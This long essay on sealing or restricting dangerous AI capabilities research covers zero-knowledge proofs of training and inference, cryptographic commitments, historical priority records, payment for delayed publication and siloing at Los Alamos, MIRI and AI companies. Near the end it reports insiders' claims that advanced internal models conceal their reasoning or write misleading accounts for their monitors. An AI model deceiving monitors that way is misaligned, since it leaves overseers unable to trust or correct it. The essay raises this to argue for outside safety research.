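About two weeks later, Trail of Bits published a proof that claimed fewer operations and qubits than Google's, and no Toffoli gates. The company had exploited flaws in Google's checking program rather than made a discovery in quantum computing. The flaws let a specially prepared circuit pass every test while the program undercounted the circuit's resources. Google's original software accepted the forged proof, and nothing in the proof itself distinguished it from a real breakthrough.

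Google fixed the program and issued a new version of the proof in April. Trail of Bits says the scientific claim is unaffected, and it has never suggested that Google cheated.

The mathematics of the proof was sound, but it guaranteed only that a certain program had run, and that program had mistakes in it. A journal that relied on such proofs would need experts to examine the checking software, much as it needs referees now, but they could do this in the open. The flaws were found because Google had published its code, and nobody had to see the secret circuit to find or repair them.

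### What this would take for AI training

The technique suited Google's problem well because a circuit is both the method and the result, so running it shows what it does and how many resources it uses. With a training method, getting the trained model's score takes an enormous computation.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs by what they certify. A proof of inference shows that a particular model produced a particular output. A proof of training shows that a model was trained by a stated process on stated data. An audit proof shows only that a model or its training has some property, such as a certain score.

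Proofs of inference have become much faster to produce. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. It also cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, but that assumes a separate proof for every token, and newer systems prove the whole answer at once. *Sable* (2026) takes roughly 15 to 24 milliseconds per token for a 32-billion-parameter model. That is 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter for each token, against 30.2 for zkLLM. Part of the gain comes from a faster graphics processor, and *Sable* doesn't yet hide the model, so its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. However, it cites another new system, FlashProve, which does hide the model and takes about as long per active parameter.

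Smaller and slower set-ups are still common. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports times of 104 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 model and 526 seconds for a larger one, using only 16 tokens and ordinary processors. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a provable version of DeepSeek-V3, one of the largest open models, but says the proofs still require a lot of computation.

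Some checks require less computation but give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one that fixes a record of the whole computation in advance and then opens a few randomly chosen paths through it. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the cryptographic work takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM. But each opened path exposes some of the model's weights, so this method is a poor choice for a secret model.

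Training is far harder to prove, because it repeats a more complicated version of this computation many times. Liang and colleagues cite a system called Kaizen, which takes about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, an old image-recognition network. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take almost three years. zkDL, an earlier system, proves a step in under a second, but for a network with only 10 million parameters.

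A rough calculation shows how far proofs of training are from being practical. Suppose training could be proved as efficiently as *Sable* proves inference, and that training on a token takes three times as much computation as inference on it, a common rule of thumb. For a 32-billion-parameter model and ten trillion tokens, the proof would take about 15,000 years on one processor, or a year and a half on 10,000. That is conceivable for a very rich company, but a journal could not require it of authors.

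The amount of computation may not even be the main obstacle. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training hide the data and the weights but not the training process, because anyone who checks the proof needs to know which process it is about. A journal that wants to seal a method needs to hide the process too. The method's author could do as Google did, and feed the secret training program into a public checking program as private input. This should work in principle, but it would add to an amount of computation that is already too large.

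Liang and colleagues prove how well the finished model performs, without proving anything about its training. The auditor first decides what to measure. The developer then publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The auditor chooses the test texts only after this, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. Finally, the developer proves that the committed model gets the stated score. For the operations their prototype covers, a proof takes 131 seconds at 13 billion parameters, however long the training was, and checking it takes less than half a second.

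A proof like this could confirm the kind of figures Pachocki published, since the score can be exactly the quantity he reports. OpenAI would commit to a model, an auditor would choose the text, and nobody outside OpenAI would see the weights. The proof would show that the figure is true and that OpenAI has the model, but not how OpenAI achieved that figure, since a developer with an old method and twice the computing power could pass the same test.

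### Why an idea is harder to prove than a run

A training run is a finite list of steps, so a proof can cover all of it. The claim in a research paper is nearly always broader. For example, an author may claim that a method makes training cheaper for language models in general, including larger models than anyone has tried it on. A proof can't cover that claim because it extends to training runs that haven't happened.

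Google's team faced a small version of this difficulty. They wanted to show that their circuit works on almost all inputs, but could test only 9,024. Random sampling solved the problem because everyone agrees on what the possible inputs are and each test takes little computation. Neither is true of training methods, because nobody can draw a random sample from all the models people might build, and each test requires training at least two models, one with the method and one without.

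Suppose a journal managed to define a fair population of models and tested a method on 20 of them. If the method worked every time, its true failure rate could still be one in seven, because a method that fails that often would pass all 20 tests about 5% of the time. The result also wouldn't show whether the method works on models outside the population, such as next year's larger ones.

Authors can also choose which run to prove. If someone trains 50 models with different random starting points and proves only the best one, the proof is sound but the result mainly reflects luck. Committing to every run in advance would prevent this, provided someone checked that there were no other runs.

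For capabilities research, a journal would probably do better to rely on referees than on cryptographic proofs. It could give two or three referees computing time to try the method on models the author had not seen, and use a cryptographic proof to confirm the score of a large model that nobody can afford to retrain. The referees would still test the method on far fewer models than readers of an open paper would, and the journal would have to pay for every trial.

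## Recording who was first and paying for silence

Researchers depend heavily on credit for being first, so an author can be worse off sealing a result than publishing it, even if a journal confirms it. In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), the sociologist Robert Merton wrote that when scientists publish a finding, anyone may use it, and the only property they keep in it is recognition as the discoverer. Reputation, jobs and grants follow from that recognition. Someone who makes the same discovery a month later may get almost nothing for equally good work. Merton thought this explained why even modest scientists have fought bitterly over priority.

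Scientists have also long kept secrets to protect their priority. In January 1939 Szilárd learned from a telegram opened by mistake at Columbia that Joliot's experiments in Paris were secret. According to Weart, Szilárd assumed that Joliot was following the tradition of hiding unfinished results so that rivals couldn't profit from a hint. But Szilárd wanted physicists to hide finished results, which would put their priority at risk.

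### Why agreements to wait break down

Suppose two laboratories reach the same result at about the same time, and full credit for it is worth 10. If both publish at once, or both wait and publish later, each has an even chance of coming out first and can expect 5. If only one waits, it gets nothing. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem:

| | The other laboratory waits | The other laboratory publishes |
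|---|---|---|
| **You wait** | 5 | 0 |
| **You publish** | 10 | 5 |

A laboratory does better by publishing, whatever the other laboratory does. Joliot's team and the Americans were both in roughly this position in 1939. Each side had reason to publish if it doubted that every laboratory would keep to the agreement, even if it thought the other side honest.

A dated record helps only if everyone respects it, including the people who hand out jobs and prizes. Credit then goes to whoever deposited the result first, so each laboratory can expect 5 in all four cases and gains nothing by rushing into print. A sense of responsibility, or a modest payment, might then be enough to make it wait. Even a respected record wouldn't have met all of Joliot's worries, because he needed money to develop nuclear power and backers tend to fund people they have heard of.

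### Anagrams

Scientists were making dated records of secret results four centuries ago. In July 1610 Galileo saw what looked like two small companions on either side of Saturn. He wanted to claim the discovery but wasn't ready to reveal it, so he sent Johannes Kepler and others a jumble of letters, as MathPages' *Galileo's Anagrams and the Moons of Mars* recounts. Put in the right order, the 37 letters formed a Latin sentence, which Mental Floss' *How A Misinterpreted Anagram Predicted The Moons of Mars* translates as "I have observed that the highest planet is threefold". (Saturn was the most distant planet then known.)

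Christiaan Huygens worked out that Saturn's companions were a ring. He published this as an anagram in March 1656 and gave the solution three years later, according to History of Information. KNAW's *Huygens' discovery of a ring around Saturn* points out that he was not yet sure he was right when he issued the anagram. If he had turned out to be wrong, he could have kept the solution to himself. In 1669 he sent anagrams of 14 more propositions to the Royal Society and asked it to keep them to secure his priority.

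Robert Hooke also used anagrams. *Scientific Challenges and Encryption of Discoveries in the 17th Century Rational Mechanics* explains that he did so partly because he believed ideas could be private property. In 1676 he printed the letters *ceiiinosssttuv*, and two years later he revealed that they stood for *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"), his law of springs.

A sealed record should hide its content and stop the author from changing it later. Anagrams do the second badly because the same letters can spell many sentences. Kepler rearranged the letters of one of Galileo's anagrams into a message about two moons of Mars. Mars does have two moons, though nobody saw them until 1877. If Galileo had been less honest, he could have looked for a sentence to fit whatever astronomers found next.

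### Sealed notes in Paris

The French Académie des sciences has accepted sealed notes, or *plis cachetés*, since 1735. Anyone may deposit one. The Académie had received more than 18,000 by 2012, according to a 2013 article in Pour la Science by two scientists who have chaired the commission that opens them. Lavoisier, Pasteur and Poincaré used the system, as did engineers, doctors, army officers and artisans. About 50 notes still arrive each year, and the collection includes the earliest known intelligible recording of singing, according to The Connexion's *France's sealed scientific secrets are unlocked 100 years after submission*.

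The Académie originally examined machines for the state, and many early depositors worried about theft. The first note the commission opened, in 1976, begins with the inventor's fear that the workman building his machines will give away the design. From 1844, however, a sealed note opened after somebody else's patent application gave its author no priority over the patent under French law, and since then a note has earned its author only scientific credit.

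Under the Académie des sciences' *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004), staff wrote the date and a serial number on the sealed envelope, in a register and on a receipt for the author. The author could ask the commission to open the envelope after two years, or take it back unopened at any time.

Depositors have asked the Académie to open only a small fraction of the notes. Pour la Science suggests that most authors cared about a note only if a rival turned up before they published. The notes were insurance for people who meant to publish anyway, usually soon. Authors in Grace's scheme would hold off publishing for as long as the journal asked, so they would depend much more on the record.

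At least one depositor did have security in mind. In 1885 the physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey, a specialist in high-speed photography, deposited a method for training soldiers to shoot at moving targets, so that only the French army would benefit.

### Szilárd's postmarked page

Journals took over much of the work of recording who was first by printing the date each paper arrived. The *Physical Review* also sent authors a dated card. Mitchell (1940), a file of Szilárd's correspondence with the journal, contains a card dated 8 February 1940 for a short version of his reactor paper and one dated 19 February for the full version.

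A few days after posting the full paper, Szilárd found an error on page 21 and rewrote the page. He had a photographic copy made and mailed it to himself, which gave it a postmark of 21 February 1940. In May 1946, when the paper seemed likely to appear, he sent the copy to John Tate, the editor, as proof of when he had made the change. He wasn't sure he had ever sent the journal the new page. He proposed moving the date of the whole paper to 21 February, and asked for the copy back because the government might need it for a patent application it had filed in his name.

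Tate agreed in August to print the corrected text and returned the copy. He didn't answer the question about the date.

The postmark was never really tested, because nobody had reason to object when Szilárd asked for a later date than the one he already had. It would have been weaker evidence against a hostile rival. A postmark shows when the post office handled a piece of paper, but a cheat could mail himself an unsealed envelope and fill it years later. The episode also shows that a journal needs a way to date corrections, because authors keep finding mistakes after sealing a paper.

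### A commitment, step by step

A cryptographic commitment is a record that is much harder to fake. It relies on a hash function, as Bricman's answer keys do. One common hash function, SHA-256, turns the letters *abc* into a 64-character code that begins *ba7816bf*.

Suppose Maria discovers that a training method works far better when a certain setting is 7,316. The setting can be any whole number from 1 to 10,000.

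1. She writes a document $D$ that contains her name, the method and the setting.
2. She has a computer pick a random number $r$, about 77 digits long, and keeps it secret.
3. She puts the two together and hashes them: $c = H(r \,\|\, D)$.
4. She publishes the code $c$ and stores $r$ and $D$ somewhere safe.
5. When the time comes, she publishes $r$ and $D$. Anyone can hash them and check that the result is $c$.

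The random number is necessary because the secret is easy to guess. If Maria had hashed only the sentence "The best setting is 7316", a rival could hash the same sentence with every setting from 1 to 10,000 and see which code matched hers. An ordinary computer can do this in a fraction of a second. With the random number included, the rival would also have to try about $2^{256}$ possible numbers for each setting, and no computer could try more than a negligible share of them.

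At a minute per guess, Bricman's slow hash function would delay Maria's rival by only a week on one processor core, or by less than two hours on a hundred. Bricman couldn't add a secret random number because his scheme has to let strangers test their own answers, but Maria can, because she doesn't want strangers to test anything.

The code also ties her to what she wrote. To change her claim later, she would need a second document and random number that give the same code, and with a sound hash function nobody knows how to find them. Hash functions sometimes fail, though. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same code under SHA-1, an older function that people had used for years. If a record is to stay sealed for decades, somebody has to renew it with a newer function before the old one breaks. Maria also has to keep $r$, because without it she can't prove that the code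 came from her document.

The document includes her name because otherwise somebody could copy her code on the day she published it, wait for her to reveal $r$ and $D$, and then claim to have committed to the same document.

### Dating the code

The code needs a trustworthy date. Maria could print it in a newspaper, but a service that keeps a register would be more convenient. Stuart Haber and W. Scott Stornetta considered such a service in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). Authors would send only a hash, so the service couldn't leak or steal their work. It could still take a bribe to backdate an entry, so Haber and Stornetta proposed linking the entries together. In a simplified form, each new entry $L_n$ is

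$$L_n = H(c_n, t_n, L_{n-1})$$

where $c_n$ is the author's code, $t_n$ is the time and $L_{n-1}$ is the entry before. If the service slipped in a false entry for last March, every entry after it would change, and the other authors would find that their certificates no longer matched. A company that Haber and Stornetta founded later printed a summary code in the *New York Times* every week, so that anybody with old newspapers could check the chain. Bitcoin's ledger uses the same kind of linking.

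A journal can use this method to record dates without anyone having to trust it. But it can't do much else with a code alone, because a referee can't judge a paper from 64 characters. Grace's journal would probably have to hold the papers and use codes to prove that neither it nor the author had altered them.

### What a dated record leaves out

A record proves that a document existed by a certain date, but the document may still be wrong. In 1903 René Blondlot, a physicist at Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation called N-rays. He presented 14 notes about them to the Académie in two years, and for four of these he had deposited a sealed note with a similar title weeks or months before. Other researchers deposited sealed notes too. Then the American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory and secretly removed a prism that the apparatus needed. Blondlot's assistant still reported seeing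 the rays, which did not exist. The sealed notes could prove only who had made the mistaken claim first, and none of the depositors asked the Académie to open them.

A correct document may also leave out the hard part. In February 1901 Charles Bertolus of Saint-Étienne deposited a note proposing that light bulbs should use tungsten or a similar metal instead of carbon for the filament. He was right, and the Hungarian company Tungsram patented a tungsten lamp two years later. But tungsten is brittle, and Bertolus didn't discuss the main problem, which was how to make a thin wire from it. Mass production didn't begin until after 1910. Pour la Science concludes that nobody can really tell how far he was from a patent. An AI paper could have the same gap if it described a promising network design but not a way to train it.

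The date also doesn't show where the idea came from. On 20 July 1869 Louis Pasteur read an Austrian paper on a silkworm disease he had been studying for four years. Six days later he deposited a sealed note "to rule out any debate about priority", in which he disputed the Austrian conclusions point by point. Pasteur hadn't copied the paper, but the envelope would have looked the same if he had. The usual check is to compare the deposit with everything the author could have read by then. This is harder if other important papers are also under seal, because the author may have refereed one or heard about it from a colleague.

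### Depositing every possible answer

Commitments are easy to abuse because making one takes almost no money or effort. Someone who knows nothing about Maria's method except that it has a setting could publish 10,000 codes, one for each possible value. When Maria's paper came out, he would open the one for 7,316 and not mention the other 9,999. Each code is valid and correctly dated. Huygens could have done the same on a small scale with rival theories of Saturn.

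The best remedy is probably to require anyone who wants credit for one deposit to reveal all their deposits on related questions. The journal would number each person's deposits on those questions and publish the count. Readers would then see one right guess beside 9,999 wrong ones. The journal would also have to know who its depositors were, or a cheat could spread his guesses among friends and false names.

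The Académie's 2004 rules limited each author to two notes a year, too few for mass guessing to work. The right to withdraw a note unopened is a bigger problem because an author could remove the wrong guess and leave the right one, although the register would show the withdrawal.

A journal that referees papers before sealing them can also reject guesses submitted without evidence. If credit required data and working code, a cheat would have to do most of the research for every answer he wanted to claim. Refereeing takes more work than time-stamping, but it adds little for a journal that intends to check results anyway.

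### Who kept the credit

The withheld plutonium papers are the most encouraging case, because a five-year delay did not stop Seaborg and McMillan from winning a Nobel Prize. (Joseph Kennedy and Arthur Wahl, who signed both letters with Seaborg, did not share it.)

It helped that no outsider had published the discovery in the meantime. Three mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, were less lucky. In 1970 James Ellis showed in an internal report that two people could exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key, a possibility that most experts would have dismissed. Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found a related one in 1974. GCHQ kept all three results secret. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea in 1976, and in 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found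 essentially the same method as Cocks. The method, named RSA after their initials, now protects much internet traffic.

GCHQ revealed its part in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

| Work | Written | Made public | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1941 | 1946 | Nobel Prize for two of the authors, 1951 |
| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ | 1970–74 | 1997 | Late honours, while the five who published won Turing Awards |
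| Wolfgang Doeblin's work on random motion | 1940 | 2000 | Recognition as a pioneer, 60 years after his death |

Few people now dispute the dates of the GCHQ papers, but the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, went to Rivest, Shamir and Adleman for 2002 and to Diffie and Hellman for 2015. This seems fair, since they made the method public, and on Merton's account scientists receive recognition in return for sharing their work. But it is a problem for a sealed journal, because it suggests that an accurate record of who was first may bring little recognition once somebody else has published.

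The journal could press universities and prize committees to treat a sealed paper's author as an equal discoverer. That would be reasonable for a seal of a year or two, when the second group may well know that a sealed result exists. After 23 years, a field has grown up around the people who published, and a certificate cannot give the first discoverers the careers they might have had.

### Paying people to wait

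Szilárd saw early that credit in the distant future wouldn't satisfy everyone. When he raised secrecy with Lyman Briggs's uranium committee, he argued that for a physicist who had not yet made a name, holding back a paper was "a sacrifice which he should not be asked to make" without compensation. He suggested supplementing the physicist's university salary, perhaps from a special fund. Weart thinks Szilárd was probably responding to objections from younger men at Columbia.

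In the United States, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 provides for payment in a related case. The government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. Once the order is the only thing preventing the patent from being granted, the inventor can claim compensation for the damage it causes and for any government use of the invention. If the inventor rejects the agency's offer, the agency can pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest.

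This would be a poor model for researchers because their losses would be harder to prove. A doctoral student, for example, would have to prove that a paper nobody has read would have got her a job. An inventor may be able to show that a customer was ready to buy, though even that is hard when nobody is allowed to see the product.

In a more practical scheme, many software companies pay outsiders who report a security flaw privately, usually on condition that they say nothing until the company has fixed it. But the company gains directly from the repair, and the wait is normally short. Nobody has a similar commercial reason to pay for silence about a dangerous training method, except perhaps a rival developer who wants to use it. The money for a sealed journal would have to come from governments, charities or a levy on AI companies.

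Most existing scientific prizes are for published work. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of several famous problems, requires a published solution and then waits at least two years to see whether mathematicians accept it. A long seal could also make researchers ineligible for some prizes, since the Fields Medal goes only to mathematicians under 40 and Nobel committees don't choose people who have died. A funder could set up a prize for sealed work, with judges who read it in confidence, but it would bring winners less prestige than a prize whose reasons everyone can examine.

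Students and junior academics have the most to lose, because they have only a few years to finish a degree or win a permanent post, and selection committees mainly look at what they have published. A letter from the journal confirming the quality of a sealed paper might be worth more to them than cash. Universities would need to accept such letters and let examiners read a thesis in confidence. Senior professors can wait more easily, although their students are often co-authors.

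Most staff at AI companies don't need the money. Their employers already pay them in salary and shares, and routinely keep much of what they find secret. Recognition may still matter to them when they look for another job, as DeepMind's reported trouble keeping researchers suggests. A sealed certificate could help them get that job, so their employers might not want them to have one. The journal would also waste money by paying a company to withhold findings it never meant to publish.

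The sums for academics need not be large. If a venue sealed about 120 papers a year, as in the earlier screening example, and paid $50,000 for each to support its junior authors, it would spend $6 million a year. The greater danger is that a journal that pays more for more dangerous results would reward the capabilities research it exists to slow down. Flat payments tied to the authors' career stage would reduce this problem. Better still, the journal could pay in research funding that authors may spend only on safety work, which would move them out of the dangerous area instead of financing their next paper in it.

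### When to open the record

Authors will want to know when they can expect credit, and a fixed date is the easiest promise to understand. The Académie now opens old notes after a hundred years, which is useful to historians but too late to benefit the author. A wait of two or three years would be far more attractive. However, a fixed date takes no account of danger, so a result that is still harmful after three years would be published anyway.

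The record can instead stay closed until a particular event. In 1701 the mathematician Johann Bernoulli sent the Académie a sealed packet of solutions to a problem his brother Jakob had set, and asked it not to open the packet until Jakob had published his own. A sealed journal could open a record when somebody else publishes the same result, which is when the earlier author most needs it. But the sealed paper may contain more than the rival's, such as a working recipe where the rival has only an idea. Opening it would also confirm that the rival is on the right track.

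Separate commitments solve part of this problem. If the author commits to the claim, the method and the code separately, each with its own random number, she can reveal the claim to prove her priority and keep the method and code secret.

A committee can weigh each paper's danger, as Tate and two colleagues informally did in 1946. But it is likely to delay, because it gets much more blame for releasing a harmful paper than for keeping a harmless one sealed. Szilárd was still waiting for permission to print his reactor paper a year after the war ended.

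The journal should set a publication date in advance and let a committee postpone it only for a limited period and with written reasons. The author should be able to prove her priority as soon as a rival publishes, without asking permission. These rules bind the journal more than the author, who can still post her findings online whenever she likes. The journal can only discourage her from doing so, for example by stopping her payments and withdrawing its certificate.

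Somebody else must also be able to open the record if its author can't. Doeblin, a German-born mathematician serving in the French army, wrote his work in exercise books at the front and deposited it with the Académie in February 1940. He died a few months later. The Académie didn't open the note until 2000, with his brother's permission. Under the 2004 rules, an author's heirs could ask the Académie to open a note but not to give it back. A commitment needs a similar arrangement, because if the author dies without leaving anyone the random number, nobody can prove what the code meant.

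## Restricting who may read the work

A few people may need to read a sealed paper long before the public does. Safety researchers, for example, may have to know how a new training method works before they can study the systems it produces. Breit planned to show the withheld fission papers to a limited number of physicists. Larger organisations usually rely on siloing, dividing research so that each person sees only what their task requires.

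### How siloing works

Suppose a company finds a cheaper way to train language models. The method combines a new way of choosing data, a change to the network and a new schedule for adjusting the model as it learns. The company could silo it in five steps:

1. Classify the work. Somebody decides how much harm each part could do in the wrong hands and labels it accordingly.
2. Decide who needs each part. The people who choose the data don't need the schedule, but whoever assembles the final training run needs all three parts.
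3. Keep access lists. Each part has a list of names, and the company's computers refuse everyone else. After a leak, the list also shows whom to question.
4. Control movement between teams. An engineer who spends a year on each part ends up knowing the whole method.
5. Handle departures. The company can close an account and take back a laptop, but people who leave remember the idea. It can hold them to a confidentiality agreement. In California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters, it generally can't stop them from joining a competitor.

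The second step is hardest in research, because nobody knows in advance which information will solve a problem, and people can't ask for a result they have never heard of. The German Army's rules apparently kept news of the boron in Siemens graphite from Bothe in this way.

### Groves's rules and Oppenheimer's exception

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, is the best-known case of large-scale siloing. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that it employed about 125,000 people at its peak. General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942, and the Nuclear Museum describes him as the only person who knew about the whole project. Managers told workers only what they needed to know and forbade them to discuss their jobs with anyone except designated supervisors. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission.

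In *Groves and the Scientists*, Goldberg (1995) argues that Groves thought the scientists' work was crucial, but only one of many critical components. This makes his rules easier to understand. Someone can operate a machine that separates uranium without knowing what the uranium is for, but a physicist needs to know that to design a bomb.

At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, director J. Robert Oppenheimer therefore handled information differently. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes the rules he had settled on by June 1943. Anyone could read a document if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. Group leaders could release specific pieces of information, division leaders could give a cleared person general access with a written recommendation, and the library kept a list of who had access to what. Oppenheimer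 didn't regulate conversation, though he urged people to think before they spoke.

Oppenheimer also held a weekly colloquium where scientists from different divisions discussed one another's problems. Groves complained that they talked too much about the project as a whole. The two men compromised by admitting scientific staff but not technicians. Ben Diven, who worked there, recalls in the Nuclear Museum's *Innovation Through Teamwork* that Oppenheimer insisted everything could be discussed, but Groves still banned talk of production schedules and of engineering details at the project's Chicago laboratory and its uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

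In return for this openness, the scientists accepted strict controls on contact with the outside world. From December 1943, censors read their private mail, and until autumn 1944 residents could leave the area only in emergencies. Few AI researchers would accept such conditions.

### What the compartments cost

Los Alamos needed some of the information that Groves withheld from it. The Department of Energy calls the production schedules and engineering details "vital" to the laboratory, though it doesn't estimate how long the ban delayed the work.

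A more damaging failure came before Groves took over. Ord describes how American scientists went two years without considering a uranium-235 bomb that used fast neutrons, the only kind that would explode properly. British scientists had worked this out and sent their report to Washington, but Lyman Briggs, the head of the American programme, filed it away and didn't show it to his scientists. They learned its contents only after the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied. John Cairncross, a British official spying for the Soviets, sent them a summary in September 1941, so they had the findings about as early as the American scientists did.

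Briggs was a poor manager, so secrecy was only partly to blame. But when one official decides who needs a report, a bad decision by that official can keep it from everybody.

In a 1975 lecture, Richard Feynman described two more cases from his time as a young physicist at Los Alamos. Staff at Oak Ridge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but not that a much smaller amount could start a chain reaction when dissolved in water, so they stored it unsafely until Los Alamos got permission to tell them. Feynman also took over a group of young soldiers who were doing calculations on punched-card machines without knowing why. They had finished three problems in nine months. After he was allowed to explain the purpose, they finished nine in three months. Feynman may have exaggerated, and a new manager may account for part of the improvement, but the danger at Oak Ridge came directly from withholding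 information.

Szilárd had worked hard to keep fission papers out of journals, but he became an outspoken opponent of the Army's compartmentalization, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*. The two positions were consistent, since he had wanted to keep results from Germany, not from his colleagues.

### The spies inside

Several people the project trusted were working for the Soviet Union. Ord lists what they passed on, much of which concerned implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing the metal with explosives.

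| Spy | Position | What he passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist in the British group at Los Alamos | Detailed documents on the implosion bomb |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos | A description of the bomb and of ways to purify plutonium |
| David Greenglass | Machinist at Los Alamos | Details of the explosive lenses and the initiator |
| George Koval | Radiation officer at Oak Ridge | Details of initiators, and possibly more |

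Siloing seems to have limited Greenglass, who mostly passed on details of the parts he was helping to make. Fuchs needed to understand the design to do his job, so siloing could not limit him in the same way, and closing the colloquium would probably not have stopped him. Soviet scientists could also combine information from different spies. Fuchs and Hall didn't know about each other, but the Department of Energy says Hall's material supplemented and confirmed what Fuchs had sent.

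Ord acknowledges that the Soviets had unusual advantages, including many foreign sympathisers, but expects spying to remain effective. An AI company would also struggle to prevent it. Siloing information within the company would protect a method least from the few people who know all of it, and they would be the most useful to a rival.

### MIRI's unpublished research

In November 2018, MIRI became the best-known AI safety group to stop publishing most of its work. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), called this the most extreme reaction to dangerous research it had seen. Under the policy, which MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) calls "nondisclosed-by-default", most results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit.

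MIRI wanted to keep the results of its safety research private because they might also help people build more powerful AI. Nate Soares, its executive director, explained this worry with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates upper and lower limits for an answer instead of a single number. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so a safety insight of this kind could be published without risk. Probability theory, however, helped people discover the methods behind modern AI. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind of insight it would find, and thought it might not know for years.

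MIRI also meant the policy to help its own researchers. Some had been avoiding promising ideas because they hadn't yet worked out whether those ideas were safe to share. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Soares expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research considerably overall. He also expected it to make recruitment, fundraising and getting useful criticism harder, and to deprive researchers elsewhere of MIRI's ideas.

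Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the main secret programme had "largely failed". It had tried to find new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and control. He didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Most of MIRI's other research was also still unpublished by default, though it released some theoretical work.

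The programme was ambitious and might have failed in public too, so its failure doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake. But outside critics might have found a flaw in the theory sooner, and readers of a published account could have avoided repeating the failed approach. No one can say whether the policy kept a dangerous idea from AI developers.

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published a more detailed policy in July 2022. It classed each project as secret, private or public. Only named individuals could know about a secret project, while staff could discuss a private one within chosen groups. Each secret or private project had a document listing who knew about it. This is close to the procedure at Los Alamos, but in a small company the same few people are likely to be on most of the lists.

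### Compartments inside the large AI companies

The large companies silo their research mainly to stop theft and leaks. Dario Amodei told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that Anthropic shared each of its "compute multipliers", discoveries that make training more efficient, only with staff who needed to know. Very few people could therefore leak all of these discoveries, though more could leak a single one.

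In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its security after DeepSeek released a competing model. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, a system that staff called tenting allowed employees to discuss the project in shared offices only with colleagues who had also been admitted to it. The company also kept some of its technology on computers with no internet connection.

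Trained weights are easier to restrict than ideas because they are a large file that a company can confine to a few machines. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* discusses a RAND scheme with five levels of security for AI models, the highest of which is meant to withstand the best-equipped foreign intelligence services. Sella Nevo, who led that work, says most jobs in an AI laboratory don't require direct access to the full weights of the most advanced model, so the strictest rules would affect only small groups. A company could also require two people to approve any sensitive action, as the National Security Agency did after Edward Snowden's leaks.

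Researchers develop ideas for better training methods by talking to colleagues, any of whom can explain an idea to a rival from memory. Stricter vetting would help, but it would shrink the pool of people a company could hire. By one count, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, and many might have trouble getting an American security clearance. Dean Ball, a policy researcher interviewed by AI Frontiers, expects that top engineers would leave for a startup if they were made to live in an isolated place.

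### What outsiders lose

Safety researchers outside the companies can't study methods and models they have never seen. This matters more than it used to because, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* points out, companies now develop most of the important components of leading language models. A university group can study an older or smaller open model, but it won't find failures that appear only in the most capable systems.

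Hidden reasoning may be such a failure. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites unnamed insiders who say that the most advanced internal models sometimes conceal their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If that is true, outside researchers lack access to the models they most need to examine.

Mistakes can also go unnoticed for longer, as they can in a sealed paper. Siloing makes this worse, because the colleague who would have caught a mistake may be in another compartment.

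Secrecy also concentrates power. A company whose unreleased model is far better than anything on the market can use it to write software, do research and build the next model, while governments and the public have to rely on the company's account of what the model can do. Bostrom raised this danger of monopoly, and siloing adds to it because most of the company's staff may not know enough to object.

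### Letting some people in

Supporters of restriction reply that a developer has options between publishing everything and hiding everything. Toby Shevlane, who wrote with Dafoe about the balance between attackers and defenders, calls one of these options structured access, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and controls who may use it and how.

Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* draws on 42 interviews to study this and other attempts to control AI research. His main example of structured access is GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an API instead of releasing the weights. A developer that does this can watch for misuse, cut off a customer and change the rules as it learns more, none of which it can do with downloaded weights.

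Structured access can meet the needs of safety researchers only if it gives them enough access to run their tests. A researcher who can only send questions and read answers can test whether a model gives dangerous advice. To find out whether the model is hiding its reasoning, the researcher would probably need to read its full written reasoning, inspect its internal calculations and perhaps retrain it. Each of these additional kinds of access also reveals more about how the developer built the model.

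The developer usually decides who gets access, so it can favour friendly researchers. Users can sometimes extract more than the developer intended to share. AI Frontiers notes that researchers have recovered parts of one OpenAI model just by querying it. A rival can also train its own model to imitate the answers, as OpenAI has suggested DeepSeek did.

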